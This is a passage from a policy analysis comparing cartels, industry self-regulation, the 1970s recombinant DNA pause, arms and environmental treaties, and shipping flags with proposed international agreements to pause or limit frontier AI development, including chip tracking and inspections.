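Levenstein and Suslow's later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), found that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. A cartel that has to punish its members is probably already in trouble, so retaliation may not cause the breakup. The result still fits the theory, in which an effective threat never has to be carried out. The study also found that cartels were affected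 by changes in how much individual companies valued the future, but not by general interest rates. One member that badly needs money now can therefore endanger an arrangement that still suits the rest.

The sample includes only cartels that were legal, left records or were caught, and a very well-hidden cartel may last longer than any of these. Cartel members earn more by cooperating, whereas AI companies that slow down may give up revenue for a safety benefit that goes mostly to other people. A pacing agreement should therefore be harder to sustain than a cartel.

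Two lessons from other industries probably apply to AI. An agreement among AI companies needs a way to change its terms, because a limit that seemed fair when two companies were evenly matched may look unfair a year later. Even if no member cheats, developers outside the agreement can cause it to collapse, much as newcomers undermine a cartel.

### How the distillers' ban came apart

American distillers kept advertisements for spirits off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, although no law required it. A spokeswoman for their trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS), gave the likely reason in the Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*. The companies had only recently regained their licences after Prohibition and were politically vulnerable, so they offered the ban as a conciliatory gesture.

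Any distiller could have broken the industry's voluntary advertising ban by buying a commercial, and everyone would have known the same day. Distillers were deterred by the threat of a political reaction that would have hurt them all. This worked for decades, but the fear of a new Prohibition faded while the ban became more expensive, because brewers and winemakers had made no such promise. Bourbon+'s *Did You Know Liquor Ads Were Once Banned?* describes how beer used television to take customers from spirits between the 1970s and the 1990s, although changing tastes may explain some of the shift. By 1996, spirits sales had been falling for 15 years.

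Seagram began cautiously, advertising its Crown Royal whisky in March 1996 during a little-watched horse-riding event on cable television. In June it advertised on a local NBC station in Corpus Christi, Texas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*, the company received about 100 calls with mixed opinions, and it then bought time on more stations. The Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996) reported Seagram's complaint that the ban penalised spirits while beer and wine faced no restrictions.

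The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission called the commercials "a troubling new development" in October, but his agency licensed broadcasters and did not regulate advertising. DISCUS dropped the ban for everybody on 7 November, according to the Minnesota Daily, less than eight months after Seagram's first commercial. The other distillers had no good way to punish Seagram, and those that kept to the ban would have lost sales to both Seagram and the brewers.

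The ban outlasted the distillers' promise on the large national networks, which refused spirits commercials until December 2001, when NBC accepted them from the British company Diageo. The House and Senate commerce committees asked NBC to reconsider or explain its policy at hearings. NBC had dropped the plan by March, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials* reports. By then spirits commercials had run on more than 2,000 radio stations and cable programmes, so the networks' refusal only limited where people would see them.

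The ban had been part of a broader advertising code that distillers had followed since the 1930s, and DISCUS kept a code after dropping the ban. A review board hears complaints and can urge a company to change or withdraw an advertisement. DISCUS reported in its *Semi-Annual Code Report* for the second half of 2005 that its members had complied with every one of the board's decisions over the decades. This may well be true, but perfect compliance is easier when the industry can remove a rule that its members no longer want to follow.

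The distillers reasoned much as Anthropic did when it dropped its general promise to pause. AI companies also face rivals that are not bound by their promises, and they too can rewrite a promise instead of breaking it. The networks' role suggests that a supplier can sometimes keep a restriction in place after the companies themselves have dropped it. Cloud providers and chip makers could do this for AI, although several of them also develop AI or own shares in a company that does.

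### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international meeting had considered the dangers. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into them.

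As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the voluntary pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments that began in 1974. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk.

Biologists gave up little by keeping the promise. The pause lasted about seven months and covered only part of the field, so they had plenty of other work. Several of the scientists best able to do the forbidden experiments had signed the letter. Academics gain little from a discovery they don't publish, and publishing would have revealed the breach to colleagues and to the agencies funding the research. Nobody was yet selling a product made this way.

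Restraint became harder to maintain once there was something to gain. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, turned the precautions into rules for the scientists it funded. The riskiest permitted work had to take place in a P4 laboratory, the kind used for the most dangerous germs. Scientists who ignored the rules could lose their grants, but companies weren't legally required to follow them.

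By then several groups were racing to make bacteria produce human insulin, because drug companies still extracted insulin from pigs and cattle. In early 1977 scientists working on the rat insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The journal *Science* made the episode public that autumn, and senators questioned scientists from the university about it.

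Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard also had trouble finding places where it could do its experiments. In 1976 Harvard's home city, Cambridge, halted the riskier kinds of experiment for several months, so Gilbert's colleague Lydia Villa-Komaroff moved her work to Cold Spring Harbor in New York. In 1978 the group wanted to clone the human insulin gene, which NIH rules allowed only in a P4 laboratory. The group had no suitable one available in the United States, so that September it took the experiment to Porton Down, a British government site that had worked on biological weapons and had the necessary facilities.

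Gilbert made the trip for a laboratory his team couldn't get at home, not for laxer rules. They showered and changed clothes on the way in and out, and worked under containment as strict as the NIH demanded. They didn't get the gene, because stray material from their earlier experiments had contaminated the samples, and they found that they had cloned rat insulin again.

They had already lost the race. On 6 September a new Californian company, Genentech, and its partners announced that they had made human insulin in bacteria. They had built the gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells, and the rules were much less strict for synthetic DNA. Genentech also didn't depend on NIH funding. Scientists could therefore get around the rules by using a different method and working for a different kind of employer, without leaving the country. The NIH relaxed its rules from January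 1979, mainly because the feared dangers had not appeared.

AI researchers resemble the biologists of 1974 in that their community is fairly small and some of the leading developers are themselves worried. The short halts in AI training in 2026 were about as easy to bear as the pause that Berg asked for. A long halt would be more like the race for insulin, with large profits at stake and companies able to use a discovery without publishing it. A rule that restricts one method, such as pretraining, could also push developers towards other methods, as the NIH rules favoured Genentech's method.

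### Comparing the cases

These cases are well known because they clearly succeeded or failed, so they aren't a random sample. Fewer researchers study codes that slowly lost importance. The helpful features also tend to occur together. INPO had immovable plants, shared liability, expert inspectors, an insurer and a regulator, so we can't tell from its history which of these an AI agreement could do without. The chemical studies are the only ones here with a proper comparison group.

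The table compares the cases with frontier AI in the United States. "Exit" includes ignoring a code while remaining a member.

| Case | Ease of exit | Visibility of a breach | Shared harm | Outside backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Easy, since no member was ever expelled | Low, even after audits began | Damage to the industry's reputation | Weak |
| INPO | Very hard | High to peers, insurer and regulator, but low to the public | Very high | Strong |
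| Cartels | Easy | Mixed, and many members exchange sales figures | Lower profits for all members | None, and authorities try to break them up |
| Distillers' ban | Easy | Immediate | Political backlash, which they feared less over time | Weak, apart from the national networks |
| DNA moratorium and later rules | Hard for scientists with grants, easier for companies | High for published work | Accidents and loss of public trust | Research funders |
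| Frontier AI companies | Easy to rewrite a promise, hard to leave the country | High for releases, low for internal work | Potentially very high, but rivals can gain from a delay | Some state laws, but no federal regulator |

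## What treaty compliance shows

A treaty is binding in international law, unlike a company's voluntary promise. States seem to comply with most of the treaties they sign, even though no higher authority can force them to. Scholars have long disagreed about whether the treaties cause this behavior, and the answer matters for judging how much an AI treaty without penalties could achieve.

### Why states keep most treaties

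In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states are generally inclined to keep their treaties. They concede that no statistics could confirm this, since nobody knows how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They still find the assumption plausible, partly because governments don't have time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty, so officials follow the rules unless circumstances have clearly changed. States can also refuse terms that don't suit them during negotiations, which can last for years.

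Governments also feel bound by their agreements, and react more angrily to a broken promise than to the same act when no promise was made. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, building a Soviet missile defence system would have endangered cooperation with the United States on everything else. Without the treaty, the United States would have answered the same system with a limited military or political move.

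On this view, few breaches are deliberate. More often the text is unclear, or the government can't do what it promised. Any state can stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only states run such tests. To cut sulphur dioxide, a state has to regulate power stations and drivers, which takes laws, inspectors and money. A treaty limiting AI training would raise the same difficulty, because private companies do most of the training. If inability to comply is the main problem, technical help and discussion will do more good than punishment.

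Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that compliance is high because most treaties require little. A school orchestra that stops rehearsing may still make few mistakes if it chooses easier music, so counting mistakes doesn't show whether rehearsals matter. They want to know a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In a footnote, Chayes and Chayes mention an extreme case in which members of the international whaling convention fully complied with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

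Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. Deeper cuts benefit both, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. A 5% cut holds if each country threatens to suspend cooperation for two periods after a breach. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently sustains a cut of only about 37%, even though the countries value the next period at 95% of the present one.

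Arms control gives this argument some support. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have let the two superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much more demanding, and the main powers that signed it deliberately broke it. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and Japan cheated systematically. By contrast, trade rules and their enforcement became stricter together in the 1990s, when countries that lost a dispute could no longer veto the verdict or the retaliation.

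There are exceptions. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts in missiles and warheads around the end of the Cold War without any such penalties. Downs and colleagues doubt that these treaties were as deep as they seem, because the political system that had built the Soviet weapons was disappearing.

The ABM Treaty also suggests that responses to possible violations matter. It allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, which was arguably too far, and the United States didn't react. Some observers thought the lack of reaction encouraged the Soviet Union to build another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, which Chayes and Chayes accept was a real violation.

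The good record of most treaties is weak evidence about a pause in frontier AI, which would be a very deep agreement.

### Does signing change what a state does?

Researchers have tested treaty compliance most thoroughly on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, so that an importer, for example, can always get foreign currency to pay a bill. Acceptance is voluntary, and the IMF rarely punishes a breach. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that governments comply anyway to protect their reputation with investors and traders. Countries that had accepted the article were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than similar countries that hadn't.

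In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) used the same data, which cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, and found that countries changed their behaviour before they signed. About four years before signing, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually encouraged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Signatories therefore differed from other countries before they signed, like the chemical companies that joined Responsible Care.

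Von Stein's statistical model allowed for unmeasured causes, such as a government's commitment to open markets. In this model, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing from the second year on. Selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect estimated with the standard method.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract states that mean to comply and also make it harder for them to change their minds. A government may drop its restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for the earlier improvement. They also traced much of the difference between the estimates to other choices in the model, such as how it handled time. Removing von Stein's correction for selection raised the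 estimated first-year effect only from 9.8 to 13.7 points.

Simmons and Hopkins then matched new signatories with very similar countries that hadn't signed. In the year after signing, signatories were about 24 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. But the plausible range is 4 to 43 points, and matching can't correct for unmeasured differences. Signing probably had some effect, though less than a simple comparison of members and non-members would suggest.

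A treaty that mostly attracts states already willing to comply can still be useful, because others can see from its membership which states those are. Von Stein thinks this works when the requirements for joining are demanding enough to deter states that don't intend to comply. An AI treaty could have the same effect by requiring countries to admit inspectors and declare their chips before they join.

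Finance may also be an unusually favourable field. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) combined research on many kinds of treaty and found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but most others did not. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, according to *Do international treaties work?*, a Nautilus interview about the project.

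Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators can choose that seemed able to make the other treaties work better. This supports Downs and colleagues, although states may put penalties mainly into treaties they already intend to keep. The results also give some support to Chayes and Chayes, because successful treaties seemed to work more through norms and social pressure than through slow legal processes.

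### Why stable coalitions are small

Scott Barrett's work on environmental treaties starts from the fact that nobody can force a country to join one, and that members can leave. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asks which treaties would survive under those conditions. A treaty with k members is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join:

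member's payoff with k members ≥ outsider's payoff with k − 1 members

outsider's payoff with k members ≥ member's payoff with k + 1 members.

In a simplified example with ten identical countries, each unit of pollution cut is worth 1 to every country, and a country that cuts q units pays q²/2. A country outside the treaty considers only its own benefit and cuts one unit. Members also consider one another's benefits, so in a treaty with k members, each cuts k units. Each country's net benefit is 9.5 without a treaty and 50 if all ten join.

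But if all ten countries have joined, any one of them gains by leaving. The country that leaves cuts one unit instead of ten, which saves it 49.5. The remaining nine respond by cutting nine units each instead of ten. Total cuts fall from 100 to 82, so the country that left loses 18 in benefits. Its net gain from leaving is 31.5, so the full treaty collapses.

With three members, a country that left would save 4 and lose 4, so no member has a reason to leave. The members get 11.5 each and the outsiders 15.5. An outsider that joined would get only 14, so none does. This treaty achieves about 12% of the possible gain. With 100 countries there would still be only three members, and the treaty would achieve about 0.1%.

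In more general versions, larger coalitions can be stable, but only when they add little benefit. *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022) finds that many countries will join if cutting pollution becomes much cheaper, but they could then get the same benefits by acting separately.

Barrett also considers a repeated game in which members can punish a country that cheats. A threat to stop cutting pollution altogether wouldn't be credible, because carrying it out would hurt the other members too, and after a breach they would rather forgive the cheat and start again. Barrett therefore allows only punishments that the others would still want to carry out after a breach, and these are too mild to sustain a large and valuable agreement.

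The prospects are better if few countries matter, and only a handful of states can build frontier AI. With only three countries in the example, all of them would join. But staying out of an AI pause might give a country a military advantage over the members, which is a stronger temptation than the money a country saves by staying out of a pollution treaty while others clean the air.

### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders

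Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, far more countries than the simple model can explain. The treaty limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The negotiators feared that production would move to countries outside the treaty.

They therefore restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later stopped exporting CFCs to them and importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could escape the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits. Moving a factory to a non-member country was much less attractive if its owner could no longer sell to members.

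In the example with ten countries, suppose an outsider loses 3.5 for every member that stops trading with it. A country that leaves the full treaty then loses 31.5 in trade with the nine remaining members, which cancels its gain from leaving, so all ten can stay together. The threat to stop trading is also easier to believe than Barrett's threat to pollute more. Restricting trade can hurt members too, but it protects their manufacturers from competitors who don't have to follow the rules.

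The restrictions probably weren't the only reason for the protocol's success. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and a fund set up in 1990 helped developing countries pay for the change. Downs and colleagues considered the protocol shallow because most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it. But while the original text required only a 50% cut in CFCs, members later agreed to phase them out almost completely.

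Membership also didn't guarantee compliance. Production of CFC-11, which is used to make foam, should have ended worldwide by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers were illegally using CFC-11 because it was cheap. China tightened enforcement, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

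The companies didn't need to move to a country outside the treaty, because they could break the law at home. Their emissions continued for years before anyone reported the increase, even though the gas spreads around the world and scientists routinely measure it. Secret AI training leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so inspectors would have to track chips and electricity use and find informants.

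### German weapons work abroad

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have tanks, submarines, military aircraft or poison gas. Allied inspectors worked inside the country until January 1927. The German armed forces and arms companies moved some of the forbidden work to countries that weren't parties to the treaty.

In the Soviet Union, the German army ran a flying school at Lipetsk, a tank school near Kazan and a site for testing poison gas. In the Netherlands, German shipyards set up a design office in 1922 with the navy's support. Their submarine engineers kept in practice there by designing boats for foreign customers, including Finland and Turkey. In Sweden, engineers from the German arms maker Krupp developed guns with Bofors, in which Krupp had a large stake.

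The Treaty of Versailles had addressed part of this by requiring Germany not to send military missions abroad and to stop its citizens from leaving to train foreign forces. But the Allies depended on Germany to enforce these rules against itself, and the host countries had no duty to help. The Soviet Union also gained training and technology from the arrangement.

The work abroad was small. Lipetsk trained only about 120 fighter pilots in eight years, and Germany couldn't build a large army in secret in other countries. Rearmament on that scale began only after Hitler came to power in 1933. But the projects abroad preserved skills and produced designs for later use. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have submarines again, and the German navy commissioned its first new one less than two weeks later. Its design was closely related to that of a boat the Dutch office had designed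 for Finland.

Discovery did not stop the work either. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed part of the cooperation with the Soviet Union, and the scandal helped bring down the German government. The Allied inspectors left the following month anyway, and the Soviet sites stayed open until 1933. Downs and colleagues stress, in discussing naval treaties, that detecting a breach is useful mainly because of the response it provokes.

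A country evading an AI agreement could similarly send a small team abroad to work on better training methods. The team would need far fewer chips than a company training a frontier model, and its methods could save the country a lot of time if the agreement collapsed.

### Ships under other flags

Shipowners can change the law that governs a ship without changing where it sails. Every merchant ship must be registered in a country, whose flag it flies and whose rules apply on board. Some countries will register almost anybody's ships for a fee. In the 1920s American owners began moving ships to Panama, partly to avoid labour rules and partly to serve alcohol to passengers during Prohibition. Today three such registries, in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, account for more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage.

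These are called flags of convenience. A shipowner in Athens or New York may have no other connection with the flag state, which earns fees from ships and so has a reason not to drive them away. Owners can therefore switch flags easily, and a country that adopts strict rules alone mostly loses its fleet.

Ports have recovered some of the lost control. In 1982, after the tanker Amoco Cadiz spilled its oil on the coast of Brittany, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate inspections of foreign ships. Inspectors can detain a ship until its owner repairs it, and they publish how well each flag's ships perform. Ships under flags with poor records face more inspections, which take up their owners' time.

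Some maritime treaties also require ports to treat ships from non-member states no more favourably than those from member states, so an owner can't escape the standard just by choosing a flag state that never signed. This has led registries to compete on their inspection records. Liberia and the Marshall Islands now have good records in Europe, because a flag that gets ships detained loses business.

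Port inspections have limits, since officials see the ship in harbour and learn much less about what its crew does at sea. Owners can also avoid strict ports. Since 2022 a "shadow fleet" of old tankers has carried Russian oil despite Western sanctions, often with unclear ownership and sometimes under false flags. The owners of these ships have customers elsewhere and don't need to use European ports.

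For AI, the equivalent of a port is a large market or a cloud provider. Either can set conditions for a developer, regardless of where the developer is registered. But a ship has to dock to earn money, whereas a developer can use a dangerous model internally without offering it to customers, so controlling sales would miss some of the most important cases.

### A legal way out

States can also leave many treaties openly. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, who counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945, explained in 2005 why states include exit clauses. A government that doesn't know how burdensome a treaty will become is more willing to join if it can leave, and it may accept stricter terms. But an easy exit makes each member's promise less valuable to the others, and a state can threaten to withdraw whenever it wants concessions.

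Chayes and Chayes point out that lawful withdrawal from a treaty may still weaken the arrangement it supports. In December 2001, the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the ABM Treaty. Its withdrawal was legal, but it ended the treaty's limits on missile defence.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) makes leaving slightly harder by requiring a state to give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that one more day's notice was enough. The exit clause didn't require it to give up anything it had acquired as a member, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

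Notice periods help if the other members can use the time. In Gan's example of a joint pause, a country that resumes secretly after two years needs less than six months to catch up, so six months' notice would offer little protection if the departing country could resume work at once. The notice would be more useful if the country had to maintain the pause and keep admitting inspectors until it expired.

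Some commitments have no formal exit. States can't rescind their acceptance of Article VIII, and many accepted it anyway, but they could wait until they felt ready. An AI pause couldn't offer that freedom to wait, because it would be of little use until the leading countries had joined.

### What proposed AI agreements do about outsiders

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes trade restrictions similar to the Montreal Protocol's. An international agency would check each country's rules for frontier AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified regulatory system couldn't import advanced AI chips. A developer that moved to such a country would struggle to get new hardware, and the country would have to give up chip imports to attract it.

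The chip industry makes this more practical than for most goods. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore cut off most outsiders. The certificate would also screen countries, because a country would have to regulate its developers before it got the chips.

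The threat is weakest against China, which makes some of its own chips and already faces US export controls. For China, access to better chips would mainly be a reward for joining. The reward could still be attractive, but American officials would have to trust the inspections enough to supply a rival.

Belfield also wants to track chips. Each advanced chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would follow it from owner to owner and carry out random checks. Later chips might contain features that report their location. American cloud companies would tell the government about large jobs that foreign customers run in their data centres, including data centres abroad. Chips shipped before the registry existed would be harder to find. Belfield accepts that the approach would be much less useful if better algorithms sharply reduced the compute needed for frontier AI, or if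 developers could spread training over many small sites.

In Gan's summary of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI is as good as the best human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause they declare their compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. If either country had already moved chips to a third country, inspectors could miss them unless they also had sales records or access to that country.

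Researchers are harder for a treaty to cover than chips. Plan A would make research transparent, which helps only if the researchers work where inspectors can see them. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposed a draft treaty that goes further. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The institute admits that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

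A ban on research would require much more intrusive checks than counting chips, because testing a good idea may take only a small experiment. Governments could pay researchers to stay, as Western countries paid Russian weapons scientists in the 1990s, but some might still accept an offer from a country outside the treaty. Their own government could forbid them to do the banned research there, as the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to do with its military instructors, but it would still need the host country's help to find out what they were working on.
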